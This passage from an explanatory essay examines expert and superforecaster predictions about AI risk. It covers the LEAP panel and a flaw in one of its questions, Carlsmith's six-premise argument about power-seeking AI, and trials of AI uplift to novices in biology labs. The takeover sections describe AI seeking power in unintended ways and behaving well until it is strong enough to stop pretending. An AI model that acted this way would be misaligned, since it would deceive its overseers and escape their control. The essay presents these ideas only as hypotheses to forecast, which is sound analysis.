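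However, that top fifth contained only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts with one another. They were no better at predicting the experts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert whose views happened to be close to the superforecasters' could score well without special insight. The conformity objection therefore applies more to any later decision to trust the people with the highest reciprocal scores than to the forecasts.

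### A panel that keeps answering

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly, whereas a single tournament records what people thought in one year. It began in June 2025 and is due to continue into 2028. Its first report covered 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. About a quarter of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

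LEAP describes its surveys as monthly, but the pace has been closer to one every six weeks, since the ninth closed about a year after the first began. Not everyone answers every survey. According to LEAP (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the second. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

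Panellists answer many questions with three numbers, their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. If these are 9, 18 and 30 for some quantity in 2030, the panellist sees a one-in-four chance that it will be below 9, an even chance that it will be below 18, and a one-in-four chance that it will exceed 30. Researchers can use the spread of these answers to separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. In the first three surveys, each accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts. A panel's median doesn't show either one, but a scenario's author might respond to them differently. Uncertainty shared by everyone may mean that the missing evidence doesn't exist yet, while disagreement between confident people may mean that some of them know something the others don't.

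Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and the first three surveys produced 1.7 million words. The researchers use these explanations to identify the mechanisms that people with high and low forecasts have in mind. In the ninth survey, for example, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything could kill 10% of humanity. A scenario with that many deaths should therefore explain why smaller disasters did not lead governments to prevent it. LEAP also asked panellists to list AI's cognitive limitations, then turned the most common replies into a forecasting question for the next survey.

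Asking the same people a question twice shows whether they have changed their minds. LEAP has twice asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, about nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the rise can't come from a change in who answered. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

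### When a share of votes became a probability

In the survey for its first report, LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and compresses years of research into days or weeks. LEAP reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the best match, although the survey had not asked for that probability.

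These are different quantities, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard (2025), who makes this comparison in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, noticed the problem in November 2025, about ten days after the report appeared. titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*'s timeline models, then worked through the mathematics and persuaded the institute that it had made an error.

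Two imaginary panellists show how much the wording matters. The first thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 75% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% otherwise, so she expects an average share of 0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 10% = 23%. The second gives rapid progress a 5% chance. He expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% otherwise, so he expects an average share of 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. They give the same answer, although the first thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the second does.

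As titotal pointed out, the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards answering with the average, 23%. If it used the unsquared error, the first panellist should answer 10% and the second 20%, because those are the shares each thinks most likely. Few people are likely to make this calculation halfway through a long survey. Some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

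The institute asked about votes because there will be no official record in 2030 of whether progress was "rapid", but LEAP can count its panellists' answers and reward those who predicted them. Scoring the predictions by squared error would recover people's probabilities if the whole panel were sure to agree on what had happened. For example, someone who thought a volcano had a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 should then predict that 51% of volcanologists will say it has erupted. Bouchard, who used the volcano to show how confusing such a question is, thought the natural answer would be 100%. The panel is also unlikely to be unanimous when it is judging three broad descriptions of AI progress.

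By early December the institute had revised both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The number is the same, and no rewording can show which question each person answered. The error affected one of 18 questions, so it does not undermine the report's other findings, but it concerned the result that readers could most easily mistake for a forecast of transformative AI. titotal suggested asking panellists for their own probability first and then, separately, for a prediction about the panel. The institute had collected those two answers separately in its 2022 tournament.

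Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario, in which household robots load dishwashers in some homes, was too ambitious and could push people's answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that some participants thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Testing the objection would require giving different panellists different scenarios.

An earlier survey had shown how much wording can change answers. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. That guess is worth testing before anyone relies on the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

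LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked about a vote more carefully. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the likely year if that happens. The experts' median probability was 80%. Assuming the panel does agree, their median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. If one person held all these median views, the overall chance would not reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. Summarizing the results as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out that assumption and the delay between building such a system and convincing more than half the panel that it exists.

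## What do forecasters say about each step of a takeover scenario?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive address only the start of a takeover scenario. The AI usually then has to speed up its own development, pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and overcome everyone who tries to stop it. Forecasters have made numerical forecasts for each of these steps. They disagree more about whether people could contain the damage than about how capable AI will become.

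### Would automated research make AI improve faster?

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about this step. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI, but only five had an advanced degree in a relevant subject or had done machine learning research, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a company trains a new model with twice the computing power of the last one, using algorithms that need only half as much for the same performance, its effective compute quadruples. The survey asked for the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would make progress at least three times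 as fast.

This standard is demanding because participants thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. If the six years brought 12 doublings of effective compute, half from computing power and half from algorithms, computing power would supply two doublings in two years at its usual pace. Algorithms would have to supply the other ten, five times their usual rate. Participants thought the most likely source of such a jump was better methods for improving a model after its main training run.

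A later survey of LEAP's panel also suggests steady growth in hardware. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the capacity of the largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up about 17% a year from an estimated 36 gigawatts in 2024.

In the pilot, the median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. METR concludes that this evidence would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. A high score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day, would do little to resolve it, because many participants already expected AI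 to outperform people on it by 2027.

Nearly all the change in the forecasts came from the superforecasters. The experts may have already been almost sure that AI would manage month-long projects, or they may have thought that acceleration depended on something else. The medians don't show which. Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely even if AI overtook researchers on month-long projects. A scenario in which that acceleration follows automatically therefore leaves out a step that these forecasters doubted.

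In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the explosion depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress slows if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1, because each improvement then supplies more than enough extra AI labour to find the next one. *r* would be lower if good ideas became harder to find or if thousands of AI researchers duplicated one another's work. Someone could therefore expect AI to match the best human researchers without expecting an explosion.

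The deadline also lowers the pilot's figures. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so if AI overtook researchers late that year, it would have about a year to make up for slower progress earlier in the period. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence about the five years after such a breakthrough.

The groups disagreed again when they assumed a stronger condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The expert participants then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The scenario in *AI 2027* requires this stronger condition because AI eventually does all the research.

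The groups disagreed most about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher figures when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

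Part of the gap came from how participants read the question. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause such changes, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention. A follow-up survey could ask participants to assume that AGI exists and then repeat the question. It would need more people, since METR warns that some of the medians are fragile and that participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

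### Six premises and three sets of numbers

The pilot stops at social upheaval. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, covers the whole route to a takeover. Carlsmith, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans.
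2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

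Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the six probabilities can be multiplied. Nate Soares, who later co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave much higher probabilities than Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises. They answered alone, discussed the questions as a team and made their final revisions in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives their medians.

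| Premise | Mainly about | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is possible | Capability | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | Incentives | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder | Alignment | 58% | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | Alignment and society's response | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | Capability and society's response | 5% | 40% | 95% |
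| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | Values | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six multiplied** | | **0.2%** | **5%** | **69%** |

The pattern of agreement among forecasters is more informative than their overall estimates. These figures are several years old, and Carlsmith had already raised the overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. The second premise looks stronger now that companies sell AI agents that plan and act for their users. Carlsmith had allowed a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems would do most of the work instead.

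The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their figures gives a 42% chance that people can build these systems, want to, and find safe versions much harder to make, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. They were much less worried about the last three premises, where their figures multiply to 0.5% and Carlsmith's to about 25%, a fiftyfold difference. Their doubts about takeover therefore came from the last three premises rather than from a belief that AI would stay weak.

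Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most on the last premise, by 55 percentage points. But that premise is about whether a world run by such AI would be bad, which Carlsmith regards as substantially a question of ethics. The fifth premise affects the total more, because Carlsmith's probability is eight times the superforecasters'. If they had matched his 40% on that premise and changed nothing else, their total would have risen from 0.2% to about 1.7%.

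### What happens after the first disaster

The fourth and fifth premises depend heavily on whether people learn from early failures. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before a very large one, and thinks developers would have strong reasons to avoid causing a trillion dollars of damage. Regulators might recall products or ban some kinds of system. Countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would also fall far short of the loss of all human power.

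These are good reasons for doubt, but Carlsmith also explains how the corrections might fail. AI could improve too fast for anyone to respond. Safety measures could make a careful company's systems more expensive or less capable, leaving the company at a disadvantage against reckless competitors. An AI system could also behave well for years after its release, until it was strong enough to stop pretending. In that case, people would have no early disasters to learn from.

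Soares rejects the hopeful story for two reasons. First, Soares thinks few systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage yet too weak to kill everyone, because AI could pass through that range very quickly. Second, Soares doubts that governments would respond well to a warning. COVID-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and Soares predicted that governments still wouldn't ban the riskiest virus research or keep factories ready to make vaccines quickly.

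Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. Carlsmith thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before a desperate effort stopped it, perhaps by switching off the whole internet, this would lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing centres. Soares accepted that such a disaster might change people's minds, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would do that much damage and no more.

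Both sides of this exchange accept that a shocking enough failure could change policy. They disagree mainly about how long AI would be able to cause disasters but not take over. AI researchers can study this by measuring how abruptly dangerous skills improve between models, but historians of industrial accidents might be better at judging how governments would use the time.

The superforecasters' numbers barely changed Carlsmith's mind, though they added some doubt. Carlsmith did not find their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. Carlsmith also suggests that the two sides may consider the same arguments and differ mainly in how they weigh them. Good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this kind of judgment, which is hard to defend in writing.

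### Can six separate answers give a reliable total?

The superforecasters' median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but when they directly estimated the chance that all six were true, their median was 1%. Asked separately about out-of-control AGI, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200, which together imply at least a 2.4% chance of catastrophe. This last figure needn't match the others because it allows 130 more years and doesn't require every premise to be true, but readers could get very different impressions of the superforecasters' views depending on which of the three they saw.

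Some of the difference between 0.2% and 1% may come from multiplying medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 100%, another gives them 100% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, even though two of the three forecasters think the whole story has a 10% chance. An organiser can avoid this by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

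A more serious worry is that the method makes almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) uses an example from the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. After Trump had passed four, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Silver's estimates hadn't accounted for the fact that whatever had carried Trump through the early stages was likely to help him in the later ones.

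The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose two steps in a scenario are each 90% likely if governments are incompetent and 10% likely if they are competent, and that the two kinds of government are equally likely. Before anything happens, each step has a 50% chance. If the first happens, the governments are probably incompetent, and the chance of the second rises to 82%. A forecaster who still answers 50% has not considered what the first step implies about the governments.

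People also tend to choose middling probabilities when they are unsure. Soares points out that six premises at about 50% each multiply to about 1.6%, while three at 50% multiply to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, so Soares suspects it mostly reflects the method. Soares's own estimate also fell, from 77% with three premises to 69% with six.

Carlsmith anticipated the problem and included a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. But Carlsmith had deliberately made the versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises, so the match is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference. Carlsmith also tried low and high values for every premise and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. The central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations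 came to mind.

A long list of requirements tends to make any outcome look unlikely, so it can exaggerate danger just as easily when the outcome is survival. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which leaves only a 37% chance of surviving all hundred. Soares similarly describes a list of things that might all have to go right, such as having 20 years to prepare and finding alignment fairly easy. Three such conditions with chances of 50%, 75% and 60% would leave a 22.5% chance of survival.

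Defenders of the method reply that some stories do need many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, and splitting that into parts is the right way to judge it. If one underlying cause drives several steps, Carlsmith would make that cause a premise and ask about it directly. Carlsmith also sees little connection between how hard alignment is and how well governments respond, so learning about one needn't change the estimate of the other much. But Carlsmith accepted part of Soares's criticism and was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because in a world with a trillion dollars of damage, people may already be losing control.

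The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly defends a five-stage estimate that Harms criticises. It multiplies a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence by a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it, a 30% chance that more advanced alignment methods also fail, a 40% chance that near misses don't lead to a shutdown, and an 80% chance that the AI can defeat humanity, which gives 2.6%. The blogger argues that these figures are already conditional on the earlier failures, and that none of those failures makes the next one nearly certain. Harms replies that people can call their estimates conditional without having adjusted them enough.

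The list also omits some routes to disaster, which better conditional estimates couldn't fix. Bentham's Bulldog separately gives an 8% chance of disaster from people misusing AI, about three times the figure for the five-stage story. Harms adds that people might lose power gradually through economic competition, or that one rogue AI might hold humanity to ransom even if most systems were safe. Carlsmith describes the six-premise total as a lower bound for the same reason, but would add only a percentage point or two for other forms of power-seeking. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith doubted that the missing routes made up close to half of the risk.

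The method is therefore better for finding where people disagree than for estimating a total probability. Someone who uses it should also ask for a direct estimate, then ask people whose two answers differ which premise they would change. Good Judgment's survey included a question of this kind. Anyone reporting the total should also state which route to disaster it covers, since a reader could mistake 2.6% for the blogger's estimate of the risk from all AI disasters.

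### What the 2026 panel expects to go wrong

Three years after the superforecasters judged Carlsmith's premises, LEAP's ninth survey (19 May to 10 June 2026) covered harms that don't require AI to take power. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

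A faulty AI system that derailed a crowded train could be enough for the LEAP question, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires AI seeking power to cause more than $1 trillion in damage. The superforecasters' 70% on the LEAP question therefore doesn't mean that they had come to accept Carlsmith's premise. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

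If such an event ever happens, experts and superforecasters think there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance it will happen by 2031. Combining the median expert's forecasts gives about a 31% chance that it happens by 2035. The median expert also gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will have restricted an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Experts thus seem to expect governments to act before a disaster forces them to.

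That would give some protection against the damage in the fourth premise. It would do less against a takeover that begins inside a company, because restricting a release may not stop the company from using the system itself. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under the question's wording, this did not count because the company had already released them.

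Experts gave separate forecasts, for slow and rapid AI progress, of whether AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. In 2030, AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
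| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the century and by more than twelve before 2030, but disagreement about the speed of progress can explain only part of the disagreement about catastrophe. If one person gives rapid progress a 10% chance, another gives it 50%, and both expect slow progress otherwise and accept the panel's medians, their risk estimates for the century are 2.8% and 6%. A fivefold difference in the chance of rapid progress therefore leads to only about a twofold difference in risk. Much larger gaps, such as the one between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, must come mostly from beliefs about what happens after the AI exists.

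The cybercrime forecasts suggest that even experts who assumed rapid progress may not have pictured a radically different world. Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to almost $21 billion, or about 27% a year. Reaching the forecast $70 billion by 2031 would take slower growth, about 22% a year, even though AI in the scenario would by then have matched or surpassed the best human hackers. Experts may have expected AI to help defenders nearly as much as attackers, or doubted that victims would report every loss. They may also have extended the recent trend without fully imagining the scenario, a mistake critics also find in lists of premises.

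Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert also estimated about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Most people in those countries could lose power to other people using AI that did exactly what its owners wanted, a route that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

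### Two steps hidden inside other questions

Forecasters mostly accept that companies will be able to build very capable AI, will want to, and will have accidents with it. They are more doubtful that automating research will soon triple the pace of progress, and most superforecasters doubt that a serious failure would grow into a loss of all human power. Scenario writers often rely on mass persuasion or fast robot production to explain how such a failure leads to a takeover. These surveys give little direct evidence on either.

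Forecasters usually assess persuasion as part of a larger category. It is one of several skills that could satisfy Carlsmith's first premise, so someone could give that premise 80% and still think AI will never be unusually persuasive. The MIT Delphi panel rated it only as part of "dangerous capabilities". LEAP's question about cybercrime comes closer to addressing persuasion directly, because many respondents expected AI to increase losses through deepfakes and personalised messages. But tricking one person into sending money is much easier than persuading an army to change sides. A useful question would specify the audience, what the AI wants them to do, and how often a skilled human campaigner succeeds.

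By April 2026, LEAP had run a survey on robotics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But a forecast of ordinary robot sales would be of little use for judging a takeover scenario, in which superintelligent AI designs the factories and a government may be helping to build them. LEAP's rapid scenario doesn't test the claim either, because forecasters have to assume that AI can already match the best humans at physical work. Engineers could judge a narrower question: if AI became better than every human engineer tomorrow, how long would world robot production take to double, and then to double again?

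## How do experts judge whether AI could help a novice cause an epidemic?

Researchers can give some novices a language model, give others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do in a laboratory. They can't stage an AI takeover to see whether it would succeed, so experiments can check experts' forecasts better for help with biological weapons than for any other capability. But such an experiment tests only part of the claim that AI could help a novice cause an epidemic. For that to happen, the model has to know the biology, the novice has to get that knowledge from the model and apply it by hand, and the resulting disease has to spread.

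### What a test score was supposed to mean

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that human action would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then described 13 capabilities AI might gain and asked for a new estimate assuming AI had gained each one.

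In one of the 13 hypothetical scenarios, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in that scenario, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts' estimate of the risk rose fivefold when the survey asked them to suppose that AI reached the standard in early 2026, but they did not expect that to happen so soon. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if that happens, can consider it at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. If she considers it 10% likely, she must put the risk without it at about 0.17%.

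Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched that team. According to METR (2026), o3 also outscored 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialties. Forecasters have underestimated AI test scores in other fields too, but these participants had also said what such a score would mean for the risk of an epidemic.

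Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk was now 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed another 77 forecasters, their median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. This suggests that a forecast such as "if AI passes this test, the risk will be 1.5%" is a poor guide to what forecasters will believe once AI has passed it, possibly because people who imagine a distant milestone also imagine many other advances arriving with it. The results don't show that anyone changed their mind, because the two groups had different members.

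In the first survey, the median expert also put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly less than the 1.5% for the test score. This is odd because the practical ability is surely more alarming than a score that was supposed to indicate it. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have thought that a model that scored so well on virology would also help skilled people.

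### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested the practical skill in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

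All participants had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

The tasks represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. To count as a success in the main comparison, a participant had to complete all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

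| Task | Internet and language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four people with language models and five without them completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

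The rest of the results lean towards a small benefit. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants with AI than without it reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

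The trial also shows how multiplying the probabilities of steps as if they were unrelated can mislead, a problem critics found in estimates of takeover risk. In the internet-only group, 18% of participants assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus, which required growing cells first. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at the other two tasks, about 2% would have completed all three. Instead, 6.6% did, because people who managed one difficult task were more likely to manage another.

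### Who came closest

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its group of 77 to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions for completing all three core tasks. They place the biosecurity experts' predictions between those of the other two groups but don't give the experts' figures. The table also includes the rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

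| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between the other groups | between the other groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The forecasters were wrong mainly about the group with AI. If the true rate without AI had been 12%, about nine of the 76 people should have finished, and there would still be about a 9% chance of five or fewer finishing. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 should have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would be less than 1%.

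However, the trial doesn't clearly refute the forecasters' view of AI's relative effect. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the chance of success by 2.25, which is within the range compatible with the data.

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do with or without AI. Their median predictions imply that AI would multiply success by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The statistical model's estimate for the core tasks was also 1.3, though with a range from 0.7 to 2.4. The virologists may therefore have judged AI's contribution well but underestimated how hard their work is for a beginner. This would need testing in another trial, since the evidence comes from only 17 virologists and one trial, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are noisy.

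### Why passing an expert's test may not help a beginner

A virologist who takes the test reads a question that another expert has written in precise terms, so the test measures how well a model answers a good question. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter, describe them to the model and recognise a bad answer. The trial therefore also measured whether novices could ask a good question.

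Two-fifths of participants with access to the models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. But Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more prompting would probably not have helped much.

Another explanation is that the tasks required hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

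Biologists call skill that is hard to write down "tacit knowledge", and they disagree about how much protection it gives. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together routine techniques, which people can learn in weeks, and expert judgment, which takes years. They think biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on novices' lack of routine techniques, and point to the many students and amateurs who learn them. Most of those students had teachers, and a person working in secret would not. Still, more than half of the trial's internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a much higher share than the researchers had expected, and the tasks that most people failed came later.

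The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' lab notebooks and conversations with the models. It focuses on a planning stage of the DNA task that is done entirely on a computer, where a model should be most useful. The original data suggested that 56 participants with AI had planned correctly but only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

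But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options that happened to include the right one, and then used the wrong one. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Some of those who planned badly might have failed at the hands-on work anyway, and the 29 may have been the most capable participants. Even so, hands-on work may have been only about half as large an obstacle in this task as it first appeared.

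Novices gain a great deal from AI when all the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

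Zhang and colleagues used several of the same models as Active Site, including o3, so the much larger uplift they found cannot be due to better AI. Their participants also often scored lower than the models did alone, so people failed to benefit from some of the help available even without having to work in a laboratory. The fourfold figure has weaknesses too, because only ten people answered the written questions, and accuracy on a question doesn't measure whether someone can finish weeks of work.

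The gap between tests and practice extends beyond novices and biology. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that professional researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. In medicine, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, caution that nearly perfect scores on licensing exams do not necessarily carry over to real settings.

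### How the forecasters revised their estimates

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This change is small given that the result surprised most of the forecasters, but it is reasonable. The trial concerned only novices, and the question also covered outbreaks that start with a trained scientist or a laboratory accident. The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to build a virus by much more than their estimates of the chance of an outbreak.

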